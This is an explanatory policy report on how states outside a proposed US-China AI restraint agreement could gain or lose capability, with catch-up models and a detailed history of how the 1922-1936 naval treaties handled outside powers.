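# Non-party states and capability leakage under bilateral technology restraint agreements

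## What is a bilateral restraint agreement, and where do US-China talks on AI stand?

A bilateral restraint agreement is one in which two states accept limits on building, testing or developing a technology. The United States and the Soviet Union made several such agreements about nuclear missiles during the Cold War. Researchers have now drafted designs for one about artificial intelligence (AI), centred on the United States and China, where most developers of the most advanced AI systems work.

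An agreement between the United States and China would not bind the other 191 members of the United Nations. If Washington and Beijing both ordered their companies to stop training stronger AI models, a laboratory in Paris, Abu Dhabi or Seoul could continue, perhaps with researchers and money freed by the halt. The value of the halt would depend on how soon that laboratory caught up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On those figures, China's participation would add about a year and a half, and any further delay would depend on countries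 outside the agreement.

### Parties, outsiders and the frontier

A party is a state that the agreement binds. Every other state is a non-party, also called an "outsider" or "third state". A holdout is a non-party that was invited to join and refused. Other non-parties were never invited, or joined and later withdrew. The distinction matters because an uninvited state might join if asked, while a holdout has already rejected the terms.

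The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached. Developers reach it largely by training models on huge amounts of data, which takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

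A pause stops frontier development, while pacing slows it. Outsiders catch up sooner under a pause. An outsider that is two years behind and advances at the parties' former speed reaches their level in two years if they pause, but needs four if they continue at half speed, because it then gains only half a year on them each year. In general, an outsider that starts L years behind needs L/(1 − p) years when the parties keep a fraction p of their former speed. This formula makes the strong assumption that the outsider's own speed stays constant. An outsider that relies on the parties' published work might slow down when they do, and one that hires their staff might speed up.

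Capability leakage is the last of these effects, the extra progress that the parties' restraint causes in non-party states. The leakage rate is the increase outside the agreement divided by the reduction inside it. If the parties give up 100 units of training compute a year, and outsiders add 15 units that they otherwise would not have, the rate is 15 per cent. A low leakage rate does not guarantee that the parties stay ahead, because even with no leakage an outsider can overtake them by continuing as before, as the one in the example did.

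### Why the treaty would not bind anyone else

The parties cannot solve this by writing duties for outsiders into their treaty. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party, without its consent. Under Article 35, a duty can arise only if the parties intend it and the third state accepts it expressly and in writing. Rights are easier to create, because Article 36 presumes that a third state agrees to a right the parties mean to give it until it indicates otherwise. Article 37 restricts how anyone can later change or revoke these duties and rights. Article 38 recognizes that a treaty rule can also come to bind outsiders, more slowly, as customary international law, which is practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law. China has acceded to the Convention.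 The United States signed but never ratified it, though it regards many of its provisions as customary law.

A US-China ban on large training runs would thus put no legal duty on France or the United Arab Emirates, and customary international law would be of little help in the early years, when few states would have an established practice. The two parties can, however, agree not to sell chips to outsiders, to reward them for joining or to threaten them with penalties. These measures change an outsider's incentives to continue large training runs, but not its legal freedom to do so.

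### The talks up to December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States and China had no agreement limiting how capable AI systems may become. Calls for pacing came before the diplomacy, including a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September the heads of two leading American developers went further, as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back development at his company. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which is the outsider problem on a smaller scale, with American companies as the restrained side. Voluntary slowdowns limit capability, or at least its growth, only at the companies that choose them.

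According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. A day later, after Xi Jinping's summit with Donald Trump in Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two sides to contact each other about AI incidents. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, but the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and China's State Council "in" November. The Chinese version also kept the word AI, although the White House had said that both sides would use the new name.

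Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits AI capability. The channel might still matter in an emergency, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use. This was still unclear two months later, on 17 November, when EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, noted that public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

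In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel in the talks before the summit, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), another account of the speech, adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Shared testing methods could one day help the parties verify a limit, but they have not yet agreed to one.

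The November exchange was due around the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, when he said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).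 None of these accounts mentions a separate result for the dialogue, such as a joint text or a list of incidents that would trigger a warning.

Even as Bessent describes it, the military understanding restricts only how AI is used. Either country could train a model of any capability and still comply, as long as a person had a part in launching the operation. The understanding's scope is also uncertain. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of major military operations, a much narrower class, and Xinhua's summary of the meeting does not mention military AI. The guardrails are still undefined. BigGo Finance reported that on the same day Trump said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

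One government measure that month did directly affect capability, but it was unilateral. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Such export controls slow a rival without restraining the state that imposes them. Bessent defended that aim in his interview, saying American developers needed to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. The events of November so far support the view of Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University. She told ABC News in September that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but prize AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

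None of these steps calls for any action by third states, though China has said it wants wider rules. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, which gave them an opportunity to involve a third power. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points,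 none of which concerns AI. The fourth includes a promise of talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the US-China statements on AI contain no comparable promise about the spread of AI capability.

The two governments' next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again, according to AsiaOne.

### Designs for a binding agreement

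Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed draft. MIRI is a research organisation that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would apply well below the frontier, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum. Other articles cover chip tracking, limits on AI research, incentives for other states to join and action against states that continue the restricted work.

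Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead the agreement, but Scher and colleagues hold that a halt must reach every country to work. They expect the two powers together to attract nearly all the others or to suppress dangerous projects elsewhere. The plan depends heavily on that expectation, which no one has tested. A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. The draft limits research to slow this erosion, but a state outside the agreement would not be bound by those limits. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also acknowledged that the political will was missing.

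Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. It is a slowdown that runs to 2040, with verification so that each side can check the other. Outsiders are a problem because the slowdown would last about fourteen years, and MIRI's researchers estimate that the next closest developer would need only a couple of years to catch up. Even if both sides complied, the slowdown would need to include most capable states or have some way to hold them back.

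Compute reallocation would keep the parties' chips running but move a share of them from developing stronger models to other work, such as serving existing models or safety research. Because the chips would still be in use at home and many of the staff still employed there, outsiders might absorb fewer of either than they would after a full pause. The weakness is that a party that changed its mind could quickly return the chips to frontier training, since they would already be in place.

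## How can restraint by two leaders help a third state?

When two leaders hold back, a third state can gain by continuing its own work, because the gap it has to close stops growing or grows more slowly. The restraint can also send it researchers and money, free up hardware that has lost its biggest buyers, improve its odds of coming first, and sometimes lead a party to the agreement to seek a hidden laboratory there. Only these further gains count as capability leakage. Restraint may also slow outsiders down, because they learn much of what they know from the leaders, and this effect may be just as large.

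### Catching up with leaders who stand still

Suppose the leaders freeze their best models today. To match them, an outsider needs enough compute, good enough methods and people who can run the training. The cost of this falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the data the paper used, AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months.

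Efficiency gains normally help the leaders as well. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which gives every developer more performance for the same budget. The richest developers use the performance effect to reach new levels while others are arriving at the old ones, so the gap persists. The gap closes where performance has a ceiling. Once a program reads handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, for example, extra spending improves it very little and smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues were describing technical ceilings, but a treaty limit would work in much the same way for the parties, who would give up the performance effect while outsiders still benefited from the access effect.

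### What restraint sends abroad

A halt leaves companies with researchers they cannot use for frontier work and investors with money they meant to spend on it. Some of those researchers and some of that money would go elsewhere. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a defence of its draft agreement, concedes that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of departures could give an outside project disproportionate capability. The researchers' existing knowledge would advance the project at once, and their work would then speed it up. They would still need chips, and data centres would not move with them. But a laboratory can rent computing power over the internet, so a company might move its staff to a non-party state and keep using chips in a party's territory unless somebody checked.

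Prices can carry leakage even if nobody moves. If American and Chinese companies stopped buying chips for training, sellers would have to cut prices to find other customers, and outsiders would buy more. For a small cut in the parties' purchases, standard supply-and-demand reasoning gives the share that outsiders take up as

eθ / (s + eθ)

where θ is the outsiders' share of the market, e is the percentage by which their purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent, and s is the percentage by which production shrinks for the same fall. To take made-up numbers, if outsiders buy a tenth of all chips and both e and s equal 1, they take up about 9 per cent of what the parties give up. If production cannot shrink, as with chips that factories have already made, s is zero and they take up all of it. This assumes that sellers may sell to anyone, which export controls would prevent, and that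 the parties really do buy less. Under compute reallocation they would keep their chips busy with other work, and prices might hardly move.

A freeze can also make it more worthwhile for an outsider to try to reach a major milestone first. A state two years behind two racing leaders has almost no chance of doing so. If the prize is worth 100 times the cost of trying, an attempt with a 0.5 per cent chance of success loses money on average, while one with a 5 per cent chance returns five times its cost. The leaders' restraint can raise the odds in this way. It can also raise the value of the prize, since a company abroad with the world's best model would have no equal competitor while the parties' companies stood still. The MIRI team warns that a state might dash for superintelligence if it thought it could get there before others stopped it. The dash looks less attractive if the parties can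 restart quickly, because the outsider then has to beat leaders who are moving again. The MIRI team also expects companies outside the agreement to undercut those inside that bear the costs of compliance, which would give the companies inside a reason to lobby against joining.

An outsider's progress can also be the secret work of one of the parties. Inspectors who may count chips in American and Chinese data centres have no right to enter one in a country that has not signed the agreement. A party that wanted to cheat could pay for a laboratory there, lend it staff and bring home the results. The MIRI team lists this kind of secret offshoring among the ways non-parties could unravel an agreement. Even the possibility is damaging, because unexpected progress by an outsider gives each party grounds to suspect the other.

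### Why slower leaders can mean slower followers

The outsider's own progress might slow after the leaders stop, although the discussion so far has assumed it would not. Followers copy leaders by reading their publications, stealing their methods or trained models, and training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). If the leaders produce nothing new, followers eventually run out of things to copy.

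*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, considers a case in which the United States slows down alone and China is the outsider. It argues that China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. It puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests a larger effect over a longer period, in which smuggled chips and stolen advances could let China keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

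These are all guesses. *America First*, a newsletter commentary from August 2026, goes furthest. It suggests that American pacing might slow the whole world without any treaty, but it calls this speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. It also calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American models. For third states, the argument may be stronger under a bilateral agreement than under American restraint alone, since a laboratory in Paris or Seoul would lose new Chinese results as well as American ones.

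An economic model shows how much copying the AI Futures Project's view requires. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the follower a speed of

a + δG

where a is its own research, G is its distance behind the leader and δ is the fraction of that distance that copying closes each month. When the leader halts, copying continues for a while, because the follower can still learn from what the leader has already done. It fades as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. The catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, with G measured at the halt. For a follower that had been keeping pace, this is always longer than the raw lead if it copies at all. A six-month lead turns into a twelve-month catch-up only if copying supplied about 80 per cent of the follower's progress when the leader stopped. With a four-month lead the figure is 94 per cent, and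 with an eight-month lead 58 per cent. Gan took the leads and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so these percentages say what has to be true for its estimate to hold, and they are no independent evidence that it is true.

The argument fails for a follower that can do its own research. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind and keeps pace without copying catches a halted leader in six months. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Growth in compute over time also shortens the catch-up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and considers a follower that pauses with the leader and then secretly resumes. It needs twelve months to catch up if it resumes at once, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years, although the gap in capability is the same. A third state that joined a freeze and later withdrew would be in much the same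 position.

Copying can also be too easy for the argument to work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other states can erase most of it overnight by stealing or distilling models. A state that steals the leaders' best model matches the frozen frontier that day, however slow its own research is. Verification might create a similar problem, because Plan A would make all AI research public, partly so that each side could check the other, and outsiders could read it too. Both Parrack and Lifland et al. respond to the worry about theft by noting that a slower pace gives companies time to strengthen their security. The companies might then have a larger lead at the capability levels where it matters most, but only if they use the time to improve security.

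### An illustrative catch-up

The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider is 24 months behind, measured at the leaders' old speed, and moves at 0.8 of that speed. If the leaders slow to a fraction p of their old speed and the outsider moves at a fraction v of it, the outsider catches up after 24/(v − p) months.

| Leaders | Outsider | v | p | Months until it draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
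| Freeze | Continues as before | 0.8 | 0 | 30 |
| Freeze | Loses half its speed, which came from copying new results | 0.4 | 0 | 60 |
| Freeze | Speeds up because companies and researchers relocate | 1.2 | 0 | 20 |
| Continue at half speed | Continues as before | 0.8 | 0.5 | 80 |

Under a freeze, the delay varies threefold depending on whether lost copying or relocation has the greater effect. The 60-month figure favors the copying argument because it assumes that all copying ends on the day of the freeze. If the outsider can still learn from the leaders' old results, and copying fades as in Gan's model, it needs about 42 months.

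If the leaders continue at half speed, they advance as far in those 80 months as they once would have in 40, so the outsider has far more capable systems when it catches up than it would under a freeze. A government that mainly fears losing its lead might therefore prefer pacing, while one that mainly fears the technology might prefer the freeze. The catch-up time under pacing also depends heavily on the outsider's speed, v. If copying supplied half of that speed and slowed in step with the leaders, v would be 0.6 and catching up would take 240 months. If relocation raised v to 1.2, it would take 34 months.

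### Why a leakage rate can mislead

The leakage rate compares two changes:

leakage rate = (O₁ − O₀) / (I₀ − I₁)

O is the amount outside the agreement and I is the amount inside it, with 0 marking the amounts without the agreement and 1 the amounts with it. The measure suits carbon dioxide, for which economists have estimated it, because emissions add up and a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. At a leakage rate of 20 per cent, the parties' cuts therefore keep 80 per cent of their benefit.

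Whoever is furthest ahead sets the AI frontier. In the example, relocation adds 0.4 to the outsider's speed while the leaders give up 1, a leakage rate of 40 per cent. A carbon agreement with that rate would keep 60 per cent of its benefit. The AI freeze holds the world's frontier still for 20 months, after which the outsider can advance it. The outsider would still reach that point after 30 months with no leakage, and after 60 months at a rate of minus 40 per cent, where it can no longer copy the leaders.

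Where the leakage goes also matters a great deal. Ten countries, each five years behind, could absorb a large share of the parties' researchers and money without threatening the parties' lead for years. A much smaller amount might threaten it if it all went to the state in third place.

Economists call a good "weakest-link" when it depends on the worst performer. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere is wasted. He contrasted this with several batteries firing at one incoming missile, where only the best shot counts. AI capability resembles the missile defence, since the best project sets the frontier, but restraint resembles the sea wall. If each state's restraint is the distance it keeps below some dangerous level of capability,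 the world's margin of safety is the smallest of those distances. Once an outsider is ahead of the leaders, they cannot widen that margin by holding back further.

Scott Barrett applied the weakest-link idea to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the world could not be rid of the disease until every country was. Most countries wanted to be rid of it, and those that struggled mainly needed money and help. By contrast, an outsider that keeps developing AI may be able to stop but not want to, because it hopes to gain by continuing. Barrett treats agreements to refrain from doing something, such as spreading nuclear weapons, as a separate kind of problem, which better fits the outsider's motives.

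The MIRI team takes an extreme weakest-link view, in which a single careless project outside the agreement would make every party's sacrifice useless if it reached extinction-level capability. Gan treats each project as adding its own danger, so the leader can reduce the risk from its own project by holding back, as long as the extra safety research reduces that risk more than the extra months at each level of capability add to it. How much this reduces the total risk depends on what the follower does afterwards. In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the probability of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI is 80 per cent if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. A twelve-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, cuts this to 29 per cent. If the follower instead carries on to the end, the probability is 99 per cent without the pause and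 94 per cent with it. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's guesses and deserve little trust, but the comparison is still useful because the pause is the same in both cases.

### Matching a frontier and passing it

An outsider that matches a frozen frontier has reproduced what others had already shown to be possible. To pass it, the outsider has to find the next step without anyone to copy. In Gan's calibration, its speed at that point falls to about 13 per cent of what the leader would manage at full speed with equally capable models. The table assumes constant speeds and omits this slowdown, so it shows when an outsider could draw level but little about how fast it would advance afterwards.

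This gives leaders who slow down an advantage over leaders who stop. To avoid being passed, they need only advance as fast as the outsider's own research. In Gan's model they can do that with under 1 per cent of their compute on capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. By the same formula, they would need 8 per cent if the outsider's own research ran at 40 per cent of the leaders' full speed. Parrack makes a related argument from compute alone. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could match the Chinese pace with compute to spare. In both cases, leaders who advance at only the minimum pace stay so narrowly ahead that they have almost no time to react to a surprise.

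Leaders who are overtaken may also recover. Gan describes a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going and overtakes it after 12. When the leader restarts on schedule, with three years of additional chips, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. But recovering helps little if the follower can do something decisive during its two or more years in front, and it ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure.

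The danger from an outsider that catches up with the parties depends on where they stop. If they freeze well below any dangerous level, an outsider that matches them is a new competitor, but it becomes dangerous only if it continues. Plan A's pause would begin at about the level of top human experts, so an outsider that merely matched that level would already have an extremely powerful system and none of the agreement's safeguards. Pilz and colleagues expect more developers to be able to afford any given capability as costs fall, so the longer such a pause lasted, the more outsiders could reach that level.

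## How did the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 deal with outside powers?

Between the world wars, the leading naval powers limited their own warships and had to decide how to deal with those of other countries. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their capital ships. The treaty defined these as warships, other than aircraft carriers, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches, which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) from Foreign Relations of the United States, allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties also agreed not to start building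 capital ships for ten years, except for two British ships and some French and Italian replacements.

### Ships built for outsiders

The pause left shipyards in five countries short of naval orders, and foreign governments were an obvious source of new ones. Articles V, IX and XI therefore ban oversized ships "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party. The word "for" bars a party from ordering such a ship from a yard in a non-party state. "Within the jurisdiction" bars a party's own yards, including private ones, from building one for anybody. On an ordinary reading, the phrase refers to territory, so it would not cover a yard that a British company owned in a non-party state. Overseas data centres could create the same gap in an AI agreement.

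Article XV applied the treaty's size and gun limits to ships that a party's yards built for non-parties. It was slightly stricter than the rules for the parties' own ships. Each party could build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but a carrier built for a non-party could not exceed 27,000. Under Article XVI, a party whose yards took a foreign order had to promptly tell the other parties the date the contract was signed, the date the keel was laid, and the ship's dimensions.

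Two further articles deal with the transfer of warships. Article XVII forbids a party at war from taking over a warship that its yards are building for another country. Britain had done this in 1914 with two battleships ordered by the Ottoman Empire. Without the rule, a party could have kept a reserve fleet in its yards, nominally under construction for other countries. Article XVIII forbids parties to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship to a foreign navy. The treaty made many ships surplus, and outsiders might otherwise have bought them cheaply.

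These rules limited the size of an outsider's ships but not their number. A non-party could order as many 35,000-ton battleships from British yards as it could afford, and none would count against the British quota. The articles applied only to ships, so a party's firms could still sell guns, armour plate and drawings, or send engineers abroad. There is no well-known case of a party's yard delivering a warship above the limits to an outsider, but few outsiders could have paid for one, so the rule was rarely tested.

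The Washington Treaty had no clause that let parties respond when an outside power built warships for itself. Article XXI let a party call a conference if it thought changed circumstances threatened its security, but any amendment needed the agreement of all parties.

### London 1930 and the first escalator clause

The treaty also left cruisers and submarines without a limit on total tonnage. The naval history *Warships After London* (Pen & Sword, 2020) describes the competition that followed in long-range submarines and in cruisers of the maximum size, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The same navies that were restrained in one class of ship had moved their effort into others.

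At a conference in London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. France and Italy could not settle their own rivalry and stayed out of these limits, which form Part III of the treaty, although they signed the rest. Britain therefore had to accept a ceiling on its destroyers while France and Italy remained free to build submarines.

The negotiators addressed outside powers in Article 21, the first escalator clause, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. If a party to Part III judged that new naval construction by a power outside Part III materially affected its national security, it could raise its own tonnage after telling the other two parties by how much and why. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same categories. The clause did not require a waiting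 period, approval or proof.

France and Italy's position also weakened the shipyard rules. The 1930 treaty banned yards from building submarines above 2,000 tons for anybody, apart from a few allowed to the parties, but only once the treaty was in force for all five signatories. This condition was probably commercial, since British yards that refused such orders would otherwise have lost them to French ones. France and Italy did not deposit ratifications with the other governments that October, so the ban did not take effect.

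Nobody used the escalator clause until July 1936, when Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), Britain did this because other European navies had begun or planned more than 70 submarines, and because it had only 27 new destroyers to replace 117 that were reaching the end of their service lives. The United States then announced that it would keep the same extra tonnage. Japan chose to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, according to another newspaper report, Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*.

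Japan's total was close to a proportionate share, since its destroyer limit was about 70 per cent of Britain's. But Britain had specified only destroyers, and Article 21 gave the others no right to add submarines in reply. American officials suggested that Japan invoke the article on its own account. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the Japanese embassy's answer, which cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation" and mentioned no ship that any outsider was building. The Americans accepted this and called Japan the sole judge of its own security. Britain applied the condition just as loosely when it prepared to use the clause again that December to keep five old cruisers. Samuel Hoare, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that the general international situation had deteriorated (Hansard, 1936). By then, the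 condition about outsiders' building no longer constrained the parties much.

The New Zealand Herald worried that a Mediterranean problem had spread to the Pacific. It suspected that the American and Japanese increases had more to do with each other than with European submarines. Under an escalator clause, an outsider's building can lead to increases among the parties in this way, because each party's response entitles the others to respond. The damage in 1936 was small because all three governments were keeping old ships they would otherwise have scrapped, and the limits expired at the end of the year anyway.

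### The Deutschland and the ships that followed

Germany was outside the Washington Treaty, but the 1919 Treaty of Versailles restricted it far more tightly. Germany could replace its old battleships only with ships of up to 10,000 tons. The Allies expected slow vessels for coastal defence, but German designers produced the Deutschland, with six 11-inch guns and diesel engines that gave it a speed of 26 knots. The Washington Treaty limited its parties' cruisers to 8-inch guns, so the Deutschland outgunned every cruiser built under that limit. It could also outrun most battleships. The three ships of the class exceeded their declared 10,000 tons, the last of them by more than 2,000.

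Germany offered to halt construction of the first of the new ships in return for admission to the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships, about 24 per cent of Britain's allowance. Britain and the United States favoured concessions, but France refused because admission would have undone the naval limits of Versailles. France had the most to fear from the new ships, yet its refusal helped keep Germany outside the treaty.

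| Ship | Country | Construction began | Standard displacement, tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland | Germany | February 1929 | 10,600 | six 11-inch |
| Dunkerque | France | December 1932 | about 26,500 | eight 13-inch |
| Littorio | Italy | October 1934 | about 40,000, declared as 35,000 | nine 15-inch |
| Richelieu | France | October 1935 | 35,000 as planned | eight 15-inch |

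French designers gave the Dunkerque enough armour to resist the Deutschland's shells. Italy responded in May 1934 by announcing two much larger battleships. France then thickened the side armour of the Dunkerque's sister ship, which was too far advanced to redesign, and started work on the Richelieu class to match the Italian ships. In five years, the chain of responses to the Deutschland, a ship of about 10,000 tons, had led to battleships of 35,000 tons or more.

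The Deutschland raised the size and armour that France thought its new ships needed, but France's rivalry with Italy would probably have produced new ships in any case. In 1926, before the German ship's design was final, the French naval staff had already asked for a small battleship to hunt Italian cruisers.

France and Italy could respond because the Washington Treaty let each of them replace 70,000 tons during the pause, and the 1930 London Treaty preserved that right. The three largest navies had agreed to start no battleships until 1937, so the states that built were one outsider and the two weakest parties.

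### Separate pacts with Germany and the Soviet Union

Britain next tried to bring outsiders under limits one at a time. In June 1935 it accepted a German proposal to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets, as set out in *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1935). Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had barred from having submarines, could now have up to 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to parity if it first gave notice and discussed the matter. Britain conceded more than it would have had to a few years earlier, when Germany had asked for 24 per cent of Britain's capital ships.

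Germany promised to keep to the ratio "in all circumstances", whatever other countries built. If their building was exceptional, Germany could only invite Britain to re-examine the situation. This was stricter than an escalator clause, but the ratio still allowed escalation. For every 100 tons that Britain added against Japan or Italy, Germany could add another 35, which France then had to consider.

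The next general treaty, signed in London in 1936, was open only to countries that had signed the 1930 one. Germany and the Soviet Union therefore accepted its limits on the size and guns of ships through separate agreements with Britain, signed in July 1937. Papers Past reported that Britain negotiated the two together because Germany would not sign unless the Soviet Union accepted something similar. The Soviet Union in turn would not bind its Far Eastern fleet while Japan was not bound by the limits. Under the compromise printed in Papers Past's *Naval Agreements*, Soviet ships in the Far East could exceed the limits only if Japan or another power there did so first, and the Soviet navy could not then move them to the Baltic or the Black Sea. That condition was meant to keep an escalation in one region from spreading to another, which Article 21 had failed to do.

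In 1935 Germany secretly agreed to build only three of the five heavy cruisers it was allowed, provided that no other power started new ones. When Britain told Germany that the Soviet Union planned seven cruisers with 7.1-inch guns, Germany treated its promise as void, and Britain accepted this. Germany said, however, that it would still build only three unless special circumstances arose. German restraint therefore depended partly on Soviet building, and Soviet restraint in the Far East depended on Japan, which had made no commitment.

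In their 1935 notes, Britain and Germany called the ratio "permanent and definite". Germany ended it less than four years later, in April 1939, along with part of the 1937 agreement, as WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939) records.

### London 1936, without Japan and Italy

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty. Under Article XXIII, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five, so it expired on 31 December 1936. At the conference on a replacement, Japan demanded the same maximum fleet as Britain and the United States, instead of three tons for every five of theirs. The American delegation refused. Davis (1936), who led it, argued in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that equal fleets would have made Japan superior because Britain and the United States had more to defend. Japan left the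 conference in January 1936. Italy, under sanctions for invading Ethiopia, also declined to sign the replacement treaty.

The United States, France, Britain, several British dominions and India signed the new treaty. Davis told the Senate that all the naval powers at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the old limits and ratios, so the treaty did not limit total tonnage. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required each party to announce its building plans every year. It also kept the Washington treaty's rules on foreign orders and transfers.

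NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains two clauses that dealt with the absent powers. Article 4 lowered the maximum battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the change by the time the treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan refused in March 1937. According to a State Department telegram, Britain had planned to ask Tokyo to accept 14 inches and to avoid any building that would make others invoke the escalator and bring "the whole Treaty system to the ground".

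Article 25 went further by letting each party exceed the limits, as far as its security required, if a non-party authorised, built or acquired a battleship, carrier or submarine above them. A party doing so first had to give notice and reasons, and the parties then had three months to try to keep the increase small. Article 25 was more careful than Article 21 because it depended on a fact about a ship and gave time for negotiation, but it was also harder to use against a country that hid its ships.

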